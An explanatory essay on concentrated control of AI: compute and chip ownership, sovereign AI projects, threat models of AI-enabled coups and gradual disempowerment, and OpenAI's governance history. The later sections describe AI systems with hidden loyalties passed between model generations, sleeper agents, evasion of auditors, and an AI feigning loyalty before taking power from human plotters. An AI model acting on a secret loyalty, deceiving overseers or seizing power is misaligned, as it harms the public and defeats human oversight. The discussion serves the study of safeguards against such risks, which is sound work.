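# Who controls powerful AI, and why building it and judging it are treated as separate questions

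## What it means to control an AI capability

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and a few very large technology firms own most of the machines that run them. Almost everyone else, including most governments, uses these systems on terms that others set. Some people argue that concentrated control of AI is a catastrophic risk in its own right, because a small group with the best systems could come to dominate everyone else. Others object to such warnings, arguing that moral warnings about a technology tend to take the place of building the laboratories, agencies and laws that could steer it (the substitution objection). Both arguments depend on a view of who controls what at present, which is hard to establish because several parties can stop a particular use of AI but hardly any can guarantee it.

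### Models, compute and power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 the frontier models are the best versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and a few others. The term is relative, which matters for control because older capabilities quickly become cheap to reproduce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national dependence on foreign AI, estimates that a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. A determined state can therefore have an older model, but a frontier model is far more expensive. On the trend the study cites, a single frontier training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

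Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run such models. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a good deal in practice.

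During training, a developer uses compute to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its work well. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Running a trained model, called inference, also takes a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined. A supplier that withholds chips from a developer therefore threatens its existing service as well as its next model.

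The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts this to AI by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. This version doesn't require a social relationship, which helps because a chip maker and a hospital that depends on its chips may never deal with each other. Under either definition, a large market share is a resource for power, but how much power it gives becomes clear only when two parties want different things.

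### One request, and the places where someone can stop it

Suppose an engineer at a Portuguese electricity company asks Claude to check control software for security flaws. Anthropic's service receives the request and passes it to a copy of the weights, which runs on rented chips in a data centre powered by an electricity grid. The service, weights, chips, data centre and grid are each a control point, a place in the supply of AI where one actor can grant, limit or withdraw its use.

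| Control point | Who holds it in late 2026 | What the holder can do | Law over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's service and terms | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and others, each for its own models | Refuse a request, set the price, monitor traffic, close an account, switch off the model | Contract law; since June 2026, US export orders against a running service |
| The weights | For a closed model, the developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy | Keep, license or retire a closed model; after an open release, withhold only the next version | US and Chinese export law |
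| The cloud | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, with CoreWeave and SpaceX | Refuse or reprice capacity, end hosting | Contract law; export law of the home state |
| The data centre and its electricity | Cloud firms and specialist operators; utilities and local authorities | Delay or refuse a site or a grid connection, cut the supply | Planning and energy law where the building stands |
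| The chips | Nvidia and Google as designers, TSMC in Taiwan as manufacturer | Set prices, choose customers, limit volumes; little say after delivery | US export controls on advanced chips |

A model's provider is best placed to watch what people do with it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. The operators had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and they broke into a small number of their targets. Monitoring therefore works, but late and with gaps. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this monitoring to a distinction made by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon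 effect. A model provider can do both, while a chip maker can do little more than cut off customers, and only before delivery.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can be used without going through a provider. If the Portuguese engineer's employer runs such a model on its own servers, no foreign company can refuse the request or read it. Governments have noticed this advantage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks publicly funded AI projects outside the two leading countries. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which CNAS updated in August 2026, identifies the starting model for 25 of them, and Meta's open-weight Llama family appears in 14 of those. The developer of an open model keeps one form of control, since it can choose not to release the next version's weights.

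The company that controls a model's weights may not own the hardware the model runs on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents its hardware mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so Google owns some of the hardware a direct competitor uses. SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI division develops the Grok models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that rents hardware to a rival could use that position against it, but would lose the rent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile because the second would leave almost nothing for Meta and Oracle, and the five-company figure is safer to use.

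Electricity and land limit how much AI computing can grow more than they limit any particular use of it. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly forty billion dollars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The gap in electricity use is narrower. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones 140. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead as fragile because grid capacity, permits and local opposition all slow construction. A county that refuses a permit can delay a billion-dollar project, but it cannot decide which requests a finished data centre will serve.

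Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and Stead and Hobbs put its share of sales by value at 83% for a single quarter in early 2026. Google is the main exception to dependence on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of this runs on chips of its own design. CNAS (2026) found in May that a shortage of chip production had become the binding limit on the whole AI build-out, and argued that the shortage increases the US government's leverage.

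Law applies to all of these layers, and in June 2026 it overrode the commercial ones. The US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the requirement applied to the model's supplier and the platforms could do nothing about it. Yet even the United States does not control the full chain. It depends on Taiwanese factories and foreign chipmaking equipment, and control of one layer does not bring control of the next. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also gives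 Chinese models a way to spread.

### How concentrated the industry is

The figure that appears most often in this debate is CNAS's estimate that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. CNAS's footnote leads to Epoch AI data for May 2025, which put the United States at about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China at 15%. Those data were more than a year old when CNAS updated its index in August 2026. They are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the dataset, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20% of the world total.

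Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) gives a newer estimate by a different method. Using customs records and domestic production, it calculates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or 82% for the two together. Counted by owner instead of location, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American share is reliable, since both geographical methods put it at roughly three-quarters, but China's could be 5 to 15%, depending on what is counted. CNAS wrote that the computing power is *in* the two countries, while Woodward and Rogoyski, citing CNAS, write that the two countries *control* it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a server in Virginia may belong to one company, run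 another's model and serve customers in Lisbon.

CNAS reports that companies in the United States and China developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models, based on the public leaderboard LMArena at the end of July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index's April edition, say "all fifty" came from the two countries. LMArena ranks models by which answers its visitors prefer, so it is a rough guide to capability, but the gap between these companies' models and everyone else's is too large for the choice of ranking to matter much. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the models that other governments have had trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (individual weights). By comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

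Five American developers lead in compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for the top two overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

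Capital spending is concentrated too. In June the Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, about 2% of US economic output. It put spending on data centres by companies and governments worldwide at almost $1 trillion. OpenAI, which rents nearly all of its hardware, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

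### Owning, having access, having a say

In ordinary speech, "control" can mean owning part of the AI supply chain, having access to a model, or having a say over its use, and different parties can hold each of these. Amazon owns chips that Claude runs on but does not own Claude. The Portuguese electricity company has access to Claude but owns neither the model nor the chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department owned nothing in the chain but had enough say over Claude's use to end everyone else's access.

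Many governments are now buying ownership of AI in the hope of gaining some control over it. This policy is called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run, and in the strongest sense train, without another state's permission. CNAS counts 185 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion, keeps official data inside the emirate but runs on Nvidia chips and Oracle software. The emirate has swapped dependence on a foreign data centre for dependence on foreign suppliers, which may be a worthwhile trade.

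Switzerland instead trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus performs below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states should aim for something in between, running open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for sensitive work. They estimate this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for frontier training. A state that does this has firm control over a weaker capability but still has to buy access to the strongest models.

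### Why market concentration is not yet political domination

Most of the control points described above give their holder a veto. Nvidia can refuse to sell, a cloud company can refuse to host and a utility can refuse to connect, but political domination requires more than a refusal, which does not by itself make anybody do what the refuser wants. Stead and Hobbs set out three conditions for what they call extreme AI-driven power concentration: AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Market shares of 71 or 83% are relevant only to the first condition. The third is a poor warning sign in practice, since observers can be sure that an order is irreversible only after attempts to reverse it have failed.

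States can still overrule the firms. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that governments keep their hold over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, while a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. How these powers combine varies by country. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party is in command in China. He considers the matter unsettled in the United States, and points to the Pentagon, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while its own forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

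Small states have less reason to be reassured. Segal warns that technology firms could cut a weaker government off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The firm's market power would then come close to political power, because the government could not make a comparable threat in return. The government could find another supplier, and the firm would lose revenue, but both remedies are slow, and in June 2026 the models became unavailable within days.

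A strong state can overrule its companies, but that does little to settle who controls AI. Concentration among a few firms makes it easier for the state to direct a country's most capable AI, because officials have only a few executives to pressure. Stead and Hobbs argue that rulers and company heads have been restrained in the past by their need for soldiers, officials, workers and boards. They worry that AI could do the work of those people, which would open routes to seizing power that market statistics do not measure.

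So the ownership figures don't answer the more important questions of who decides what a given capability may do, on what authority, and whether anyone affected can refuse or appeal. They also don't show whether moral objections change the decision, pass it to someone else, or have no effect.

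## The argument that a small group could use AI to take power

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, take over a state with hardly any human supporters. According to the report, an attempt would most likely come from the head of a frontier AI project, a head of state or a military official, and it could happen in an established democracy, where coups have been rare. The person need not have planned a takeover, since in the cases described as most plausible, they want only a moderate amount of power at first.

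### Why the power to refuse matters

Even a dictator needs many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues give examples of what happens when such people are unwilling. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and whistleblowers have made it riskier for companies to break the rules. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

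In that last example, the next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor. The refusals failed to block the order, but they turned it into a public scandal, and Nixon resigned the following August. Refusals often slow an order down and expose it, even when they don't stop it. An obedient AI workforce would remove both the delay and the exposure, since no official would resign and no soldier would talk to a journalist.

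The argument needs AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out. Its authors have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems, and that can also do physical work through robots. To show how much labour one company might then command, they start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents of compute in 2030. Each performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that 40% of the capacity is in use:

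10^8 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 10^23 operations a second

Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for the average American, so together they would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

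The guess about the brain affects this result by far the most, changing it by a factor of ten thousand. The forecast for chips matters less but is also bold, at nearly sixty times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At the bottom of the range, the company would have a quarter as many workers as the world has full-time researchers and developers (about 20 million), which is formidable but might not overwhelm everyone else. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, partly because they expect AI to keep finding ways to use chips more efficiently.

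### How an AI workforce could come to serve one person

A large AI workforce does not threaten anyone's liberty if it obeys the law and many people oversee it. The report therefore focuses on three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

AI systems could become openly loyal to the people in charge through ordinary management decisions. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that these would reduce productivity. In a military scenario, a head of state presses for robot soldiers that obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader without deciding which comes first, so in some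 situations the robots obey an illegal order. In a third scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to make government and military systems follow the law, so they don't think blind obedience is the default. But they worry that "follow the law" is hard to specify. Leaders have legitimate authority, and a system that refused every doubtful instruction would be of little use to them. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also lack the information about recent events it needs to judge an order, and the person giving the order can lie to it. War or another emergency would shorten any debate about the rules. This is the most convincing of the three risk factors, because a bad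 procurement decision under pressure would be enough, without any conspiracy. It is also the easiest to anticipate, since officials, courts and journalists can argue about the rules before the systems are deployed.

A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Suppose a chief executive has sole command of the AI systems that do the company's research, and few human engineers remain to watch them. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation loyal to the executive personally. That generation builds the one after it and passes the loyalty on. The government eventually buys systems descended from these, tests them, finds nothing wrong and installs them in the armed forces.

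The report's summary cites "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to hide a goal until they can act on it, as evidence that secret loyalty is more than speculation. But the body of the report describes the deception that developers could train into models at the time as basic and easy to discover, and says that a prominent system would be very hard to corrupt without colleagues noticing. The system would also have to serve its hidden master flexibly in situations nobody had foreseen, so a planted flaw that responds to a few chosen inputs would not be enough.

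Much then depends on whether hiding a loyalty will be easier than finding one. Auditors could test a model on a very wide range of inputs, examine its internal activity, and search its training data for the unusual material that a hidden loyalty might require. Davidson and colleagues leave open which side has the technical advantage. They think auditors could fail anyway, because the company may have stronger AI or may refuse them access to the model's internals and training data, citing security or trade secrets. A law could guarantee access, but auditors with weaker AI would still be at a disadvantage.

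One developer can gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI if the cost of development drives out competitors, a government merges projects, or the developer pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its research. Inside a company, a few executives may restrict the newest system to themselves, citing security. They could then use it to plan, develop weapons and break into other people's systems before anyone outside knew what it could do. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to insert and harder to find, so the danger is greater when the risk factors occur together.

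### Routes to a coup, and the safeguards

The forum post *AI-enabled coups*, which introduced the report of the same name, combines all three in a short story. In 2030 the US government places frontier AI development under a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he orders his systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks based on those designs, and no outside body can detect the hidden loyalty because the project's AI is more advanced than anyone else's. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

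Other routes need less hardware. A company could use AI to design autonomous weapons without employing human workers who might report it. A group with exceptional hacking ability could seize robots that the military already owns. Neither would have to defeat the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so controlling part of the armed forces might be enough. A head of state could also gradually weaken courts and elections, using AI to produce propaganda, conduct surveillance and look for gaps in the constitution. This slower route resembles what elected leaders have already done in several countries, and it requires less advanced AI than the others.

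The report goes on to a long list of safeguards, which fall into three groups:

- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers would write into their specifications of model behaviour that AI must follow the law and must refuse to help with coups. Systems that do AI research would refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security.
- **Checks on developers.** Independent groups would test whether models keep to the rules and would audit them for hidden loyalties. Security would have to hold even against the company's own senior executives.
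- **Division of control.** Developers would share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no one person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Most of these measures need people with the skill and legal right to inspect a laboratory, and Davidson and colleagues ask governments to build such expertise in both the legislature and the executive. The objection that moral warnings substitute for building capacity therefore hardly applies to their report. A harder problem is that the most dangerous people have the authority to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede this, but reply that a chief executive cannot cancel government oversight alone, and that some leaders will never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity.

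They also suggest that even powerful people would choose strong protections from behind the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. But real leaders know their position, and one who expects to win has less reason to agree. The reply works best now, while several companies and parties still think they could lose.

Developers often train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. Whoever controls that version can ignore the rules in the public one. A reader of the forum post asked why anyone should produce it at all. Another participant answered that companies could plausibly do without it in daily work, make special versions for particular safety tests, and delete the weights afterwards. This safeguard would take little effort, but it would depend on someone confirming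 the deletion.

### Power that shifts without a coup

Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, has also described how a few people could end up in charge while elections continue. Her *Extreme power concentration* (2025) introduces the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She notes that the three richest men have a combined wealth of more than $1 trillion, and that nearly six billion people cannot vote their rulers out in a free and fair election. But power is still spread out in important ways, as no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. She is concerned that automation could change this by making most people's labour less valuable while giving small groups very large AI workforces.

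In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how this could happen in the United States. The candidate who promises the most generous material benefits wins, and voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. None of this requires breaking the law, so an AI system that refuses illegal orders would keep working as normal.

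This version is easier to believe than one in which robots besiege the White House, but harder to test, because rich people already influence policy and the media. If voters could still reverse the arrangement, it would be an extreme form of a familiar problem. Hadshar's scenario becomes something new only if control over information and the loss of bargaining power at work together leave voters unable to organise against the group or unaware that they have reason to. The scenario assumes this would happen, but that depends on persuasion and political behaviour as much as on AI.

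*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone, oligarchs included, could lose influence without any person gaining control. States and economies, it argues, have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens' work and goodwill less. Firms that keep humans in charge would lose to firms that don't, and the winners would spend their profits on steering politics and culture towards further automation. The cause is the same one that Davidson and colleagues fear, the end of dependence on human labour, but a ban on coups would not address it.

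Some evidence from current politics counts against this argument. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that also gives activists the means to organise, resist and expose corruption. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI inherently favours rulers. It applies less to the threat model, which depends on a future in which the rulers' AI is far stronger than anything their opponents can get.

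Hadshar is more hopeful about remedies than her scenarios might suggest. In December 2025, she told Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, that people have been designing checks and balances for centuries. She would like several branches of government to have the best AI systems, so that a legislature or court doesn't have to supervise an executive that has better tools. This would help against both a coup and a gradual shift in power, as long as the branches stay independent of one another.

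### Could the leading company overpower a state?

A gap between the leading companies could open quickly, even if they are close together today. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) starts from the observation that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and auditors and armies may come to depend on it too. This protection works as long as the defenders' systems are roughly as good as the attackers'.

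Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability once AI does most of the work of improving AI. To take made-up numbers, if capability on some measure doubles once a year, a company with a three-month lead is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same company's AI is eight times as capable as its rivals', and if it doubles every week, more than eight thousand times as capable. The rivals' systems may then be no use as a defence against the leader's, and people might have to, in Cotra's words, "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

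From there she sees two ways for the company to gain power over a state. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces while training it to put the company's orders first. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. The argument depends on how fast AI improves itself. If it improves more slowly, or if the need for money, chips and experiments holds it back, competitors have time to respond and the company's lead stays manageable.

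Cotra finds the idea of keeping several companies level unsatisfactory, because a close race leaves less time for safety work and nobody knows how to arrange such a balance precisely. She prefers two rules. A company would have to sell any model it uses internally, and it would have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify that companies follow both rules. The first rule would spread powerful capabilities more widely, which is also dangerous. The second resembles the safeguards of Davidson and colleagues and has the same weakness, that the verifier needs to understand systems stronger than its own.

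### The November 2026 estimates

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, attached numbers to the various routes. The post, by a pseudonymous author, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 November and links to a version in Forethought's newsletter. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

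Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company leader come to about 8%. The figure is low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

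That reason shows which guess matters most for the company routes. If a company leader got far enough to make an attempt in 40% of cases, and the government failed to stop 20% of attempts, the chance of an attempt that isn't stopped would be 8%. Only the 8% matches nonplus's estimate, and the other two figures are invented for illustration.

| A company leader gets far enough to try | The government fails to stop the attempt | Chance of success |
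|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% |

A ten-point change in the government's chance of failure changes the result twice as much as a ten-point change in the chance of an attempt. When two numbers are multiplied, changing the smaller one by a given amount always has the larger effect, and if government is the main obstacle, its chance of failure is likely to be the smaller number. Someone who doubted that officials would notice in time could easily reach 12 or 16% without disagreeing about anything else.

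The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought the first 80% likely, and the second 50% likely if the first happened, would put the probability of these routes at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). Much of the remaining probability would go to futures in which AI doesn't do what its controllers intend, and those have their own dangers.

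All of these probabilities are judgements, which nonplus describes as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, with wide ranges. There is no record of past cases to check them against, and the model's results can be no more reliable than its inputs. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can examine the reason for it, which is that heads of government, unlike company leaders, already command an army and a police force.

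### Would the AI keep the power for itself?

Anyone who replaces human supporters with AI must trust the AI completely, and Davidson and colleagues accept that this trust may be misplaced. Few people would stage a coup with a plainly unreliable system, but if the system only pretends to be loyal, the coup might succeed until the AI takes power from the plotters. They therefore think a coup is a risk whether or not alignment succeeds, though if it fails, the plotters lose as well.

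In the comments on the forum post, one participant argued that a coup would be an unusually good opportunity for a disloyal AI, because most people would oppose the plot and the plotters could hardly ask them to supervise the AI. On this view, if the AI still handed power back to the human leader, that would be evidence that alignment had gone fairly well. Another participant doubted this, because an AI might find a human figurehead useful for years, especially in dealings with other countries, and remove the figurehead later. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article, Hadshar reports a related complaint that most takeovers would mix human and AI ambition, and that the two would be hard to tell apart at the time.

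Suppose a takeover by people destroys 10% of the future's value and a takeover by AI destroys all of it. One commenter pointed out that if the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%, a human takeover that prevented it could be an improvement. This holds only if a human takeover is equally likely whether or not AI would otherwise have taken over. The participant who saw a coup as an opportunity for a disloyal AI rejected that condition, because if people succeed in seizing power through AI, the AI was probably trustworthy and an AI takeover was already unlikely. The coup would then have destroyed 10% of the future's value while preventing very little.

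That reply is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how bad rule by one person would be. According to the post, such rule might be worse than an AI takeover. Many precautions help against both dangers. Audits for hidden loyalties can also catch unintended goals, and tighter security protects a model from its owner as well as from thieves. Preventing one danger conflicts with preventing the other mainly where spreading power would speed up the race, which is why Cotra hesitates to keep companies evenly matched.

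### Would rivals or governments stop it in time?

Competitors are the most obvious check on a company. At the end of 2025 the two developers with the most compute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had similar amounts, so a decisive lead would have to come from better methods rather than more chips. OpenAI also rents nearly all of its hardware. A company planning a coup from rented data centres would need their owners not to notice until it was too late. These obstacles make it less plausible that a lone executive could take over the world in secret.

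Davidson and colleagues reply that the danger remains even with several equally capable companies, because executives and officials could still misuse their positions. A rival company gives little protection if the head of government is part of the plot and can give the rival orders too. Between countries, catching up may itself be the danger, since one route involves an autocracy overtaking the democracies. A competitor also doesn't have to be a developer. One reader of the forum post worried that hackers could impersonate a trusted executive or secretly alter the training code, then use a loyal AI workforce they did not help build.

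The case for governments is stronger. In June 2026, the month Cotra's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Companies obey their governments, at least while the government has the soldiers and the company needs customers and contracts. But officials knew about those models, so the order is weaker evidence about a company that keeps its best system internal and improves it within weeks. The government's power to stop such a company would be of little use without inspectors who knew what the system could do.

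Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control what the most capable models are trained to obey. That would move the power from companies to a president or prime minister. This fits nonplus's estimate that most of the danger involves heads of government. It also resembles Project Prometheus, where the state had already centralised AI development before anyone misused it.

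Warnings about coups could even make them more likely. A participant in the forum discussion described a cynical response in which leaders who take the threat seriously appoint their own allies to supervise the laboratories, so that any coup would come from their side. Another replied that such allies can turn on their patron, and that almost everyone does better by joining with others to prevent a coup. That advice is sound for most people but weaker for a head of government who already controls the security services. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want any central project to include protections against a coup from the start. But a leader who wanted to use the project for a coup would have the most reason to call it necessary and delay the protections.

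## OpenAI and the control of a company that builds frontier models

The head of an AI company still needs the board to tolerate the plan and the staff to carry it out. Both checks have been tested more publicly at OpenAI than at any other developer. Its founders set it up in 2015 partly to stop any one firm or person from controlling advanced AI. In 2024 one of them, Elon Musk, sued the others, alleging that they had abandoned that purpose and turned OpenAI into a de facto subsidiary of Microsoft.

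### A laboratory meant to keep AI out of one firm's hands

In *Introducing OpenAI*, the December 2015 announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described a nonprofit that would do research without needing to earn a return. They wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Musk and Sam Altman were the co-chairs. Altman had a more specific worry, according to emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five unelected people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant in unclear cases, so even this plan to prevent concentrated control left the hardest decisions to a small group.

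The founders built capacity as well as giving a warning, contrary to the substitution objection. They hired researchers and built a laboratory, but then ran short of money. They had announced pledges of $1 billion, but according to OpenAI, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million. By 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars a year, and they discussed starting a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

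That September Sutskever, writing for Brockman as well, told Musk and Altman that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied by threatening to stop funding the project, and he left the board in February 2018. The nonprofit's directors had final legal authority at this stage, but they depended on donors who could stop giving.

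Two months later, OpenAI published a charter in which it accepted a primary duty to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The charter gave outsiders no means of enforcing these promises.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $1 billion that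 July and much more later, and it supplied the computing power. It had no seat on the board, and on paper the directors could overrule it and everyone else.

### The removal of Sam Altman

The directors used this power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive without needing anyone else's consent. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion.

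Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. According to the argument in the previous section, people's power to refuse restrains leaders. At OpenAI, the staff used that power to reinstate Altman and defeat the board that was supposed to restrain him.

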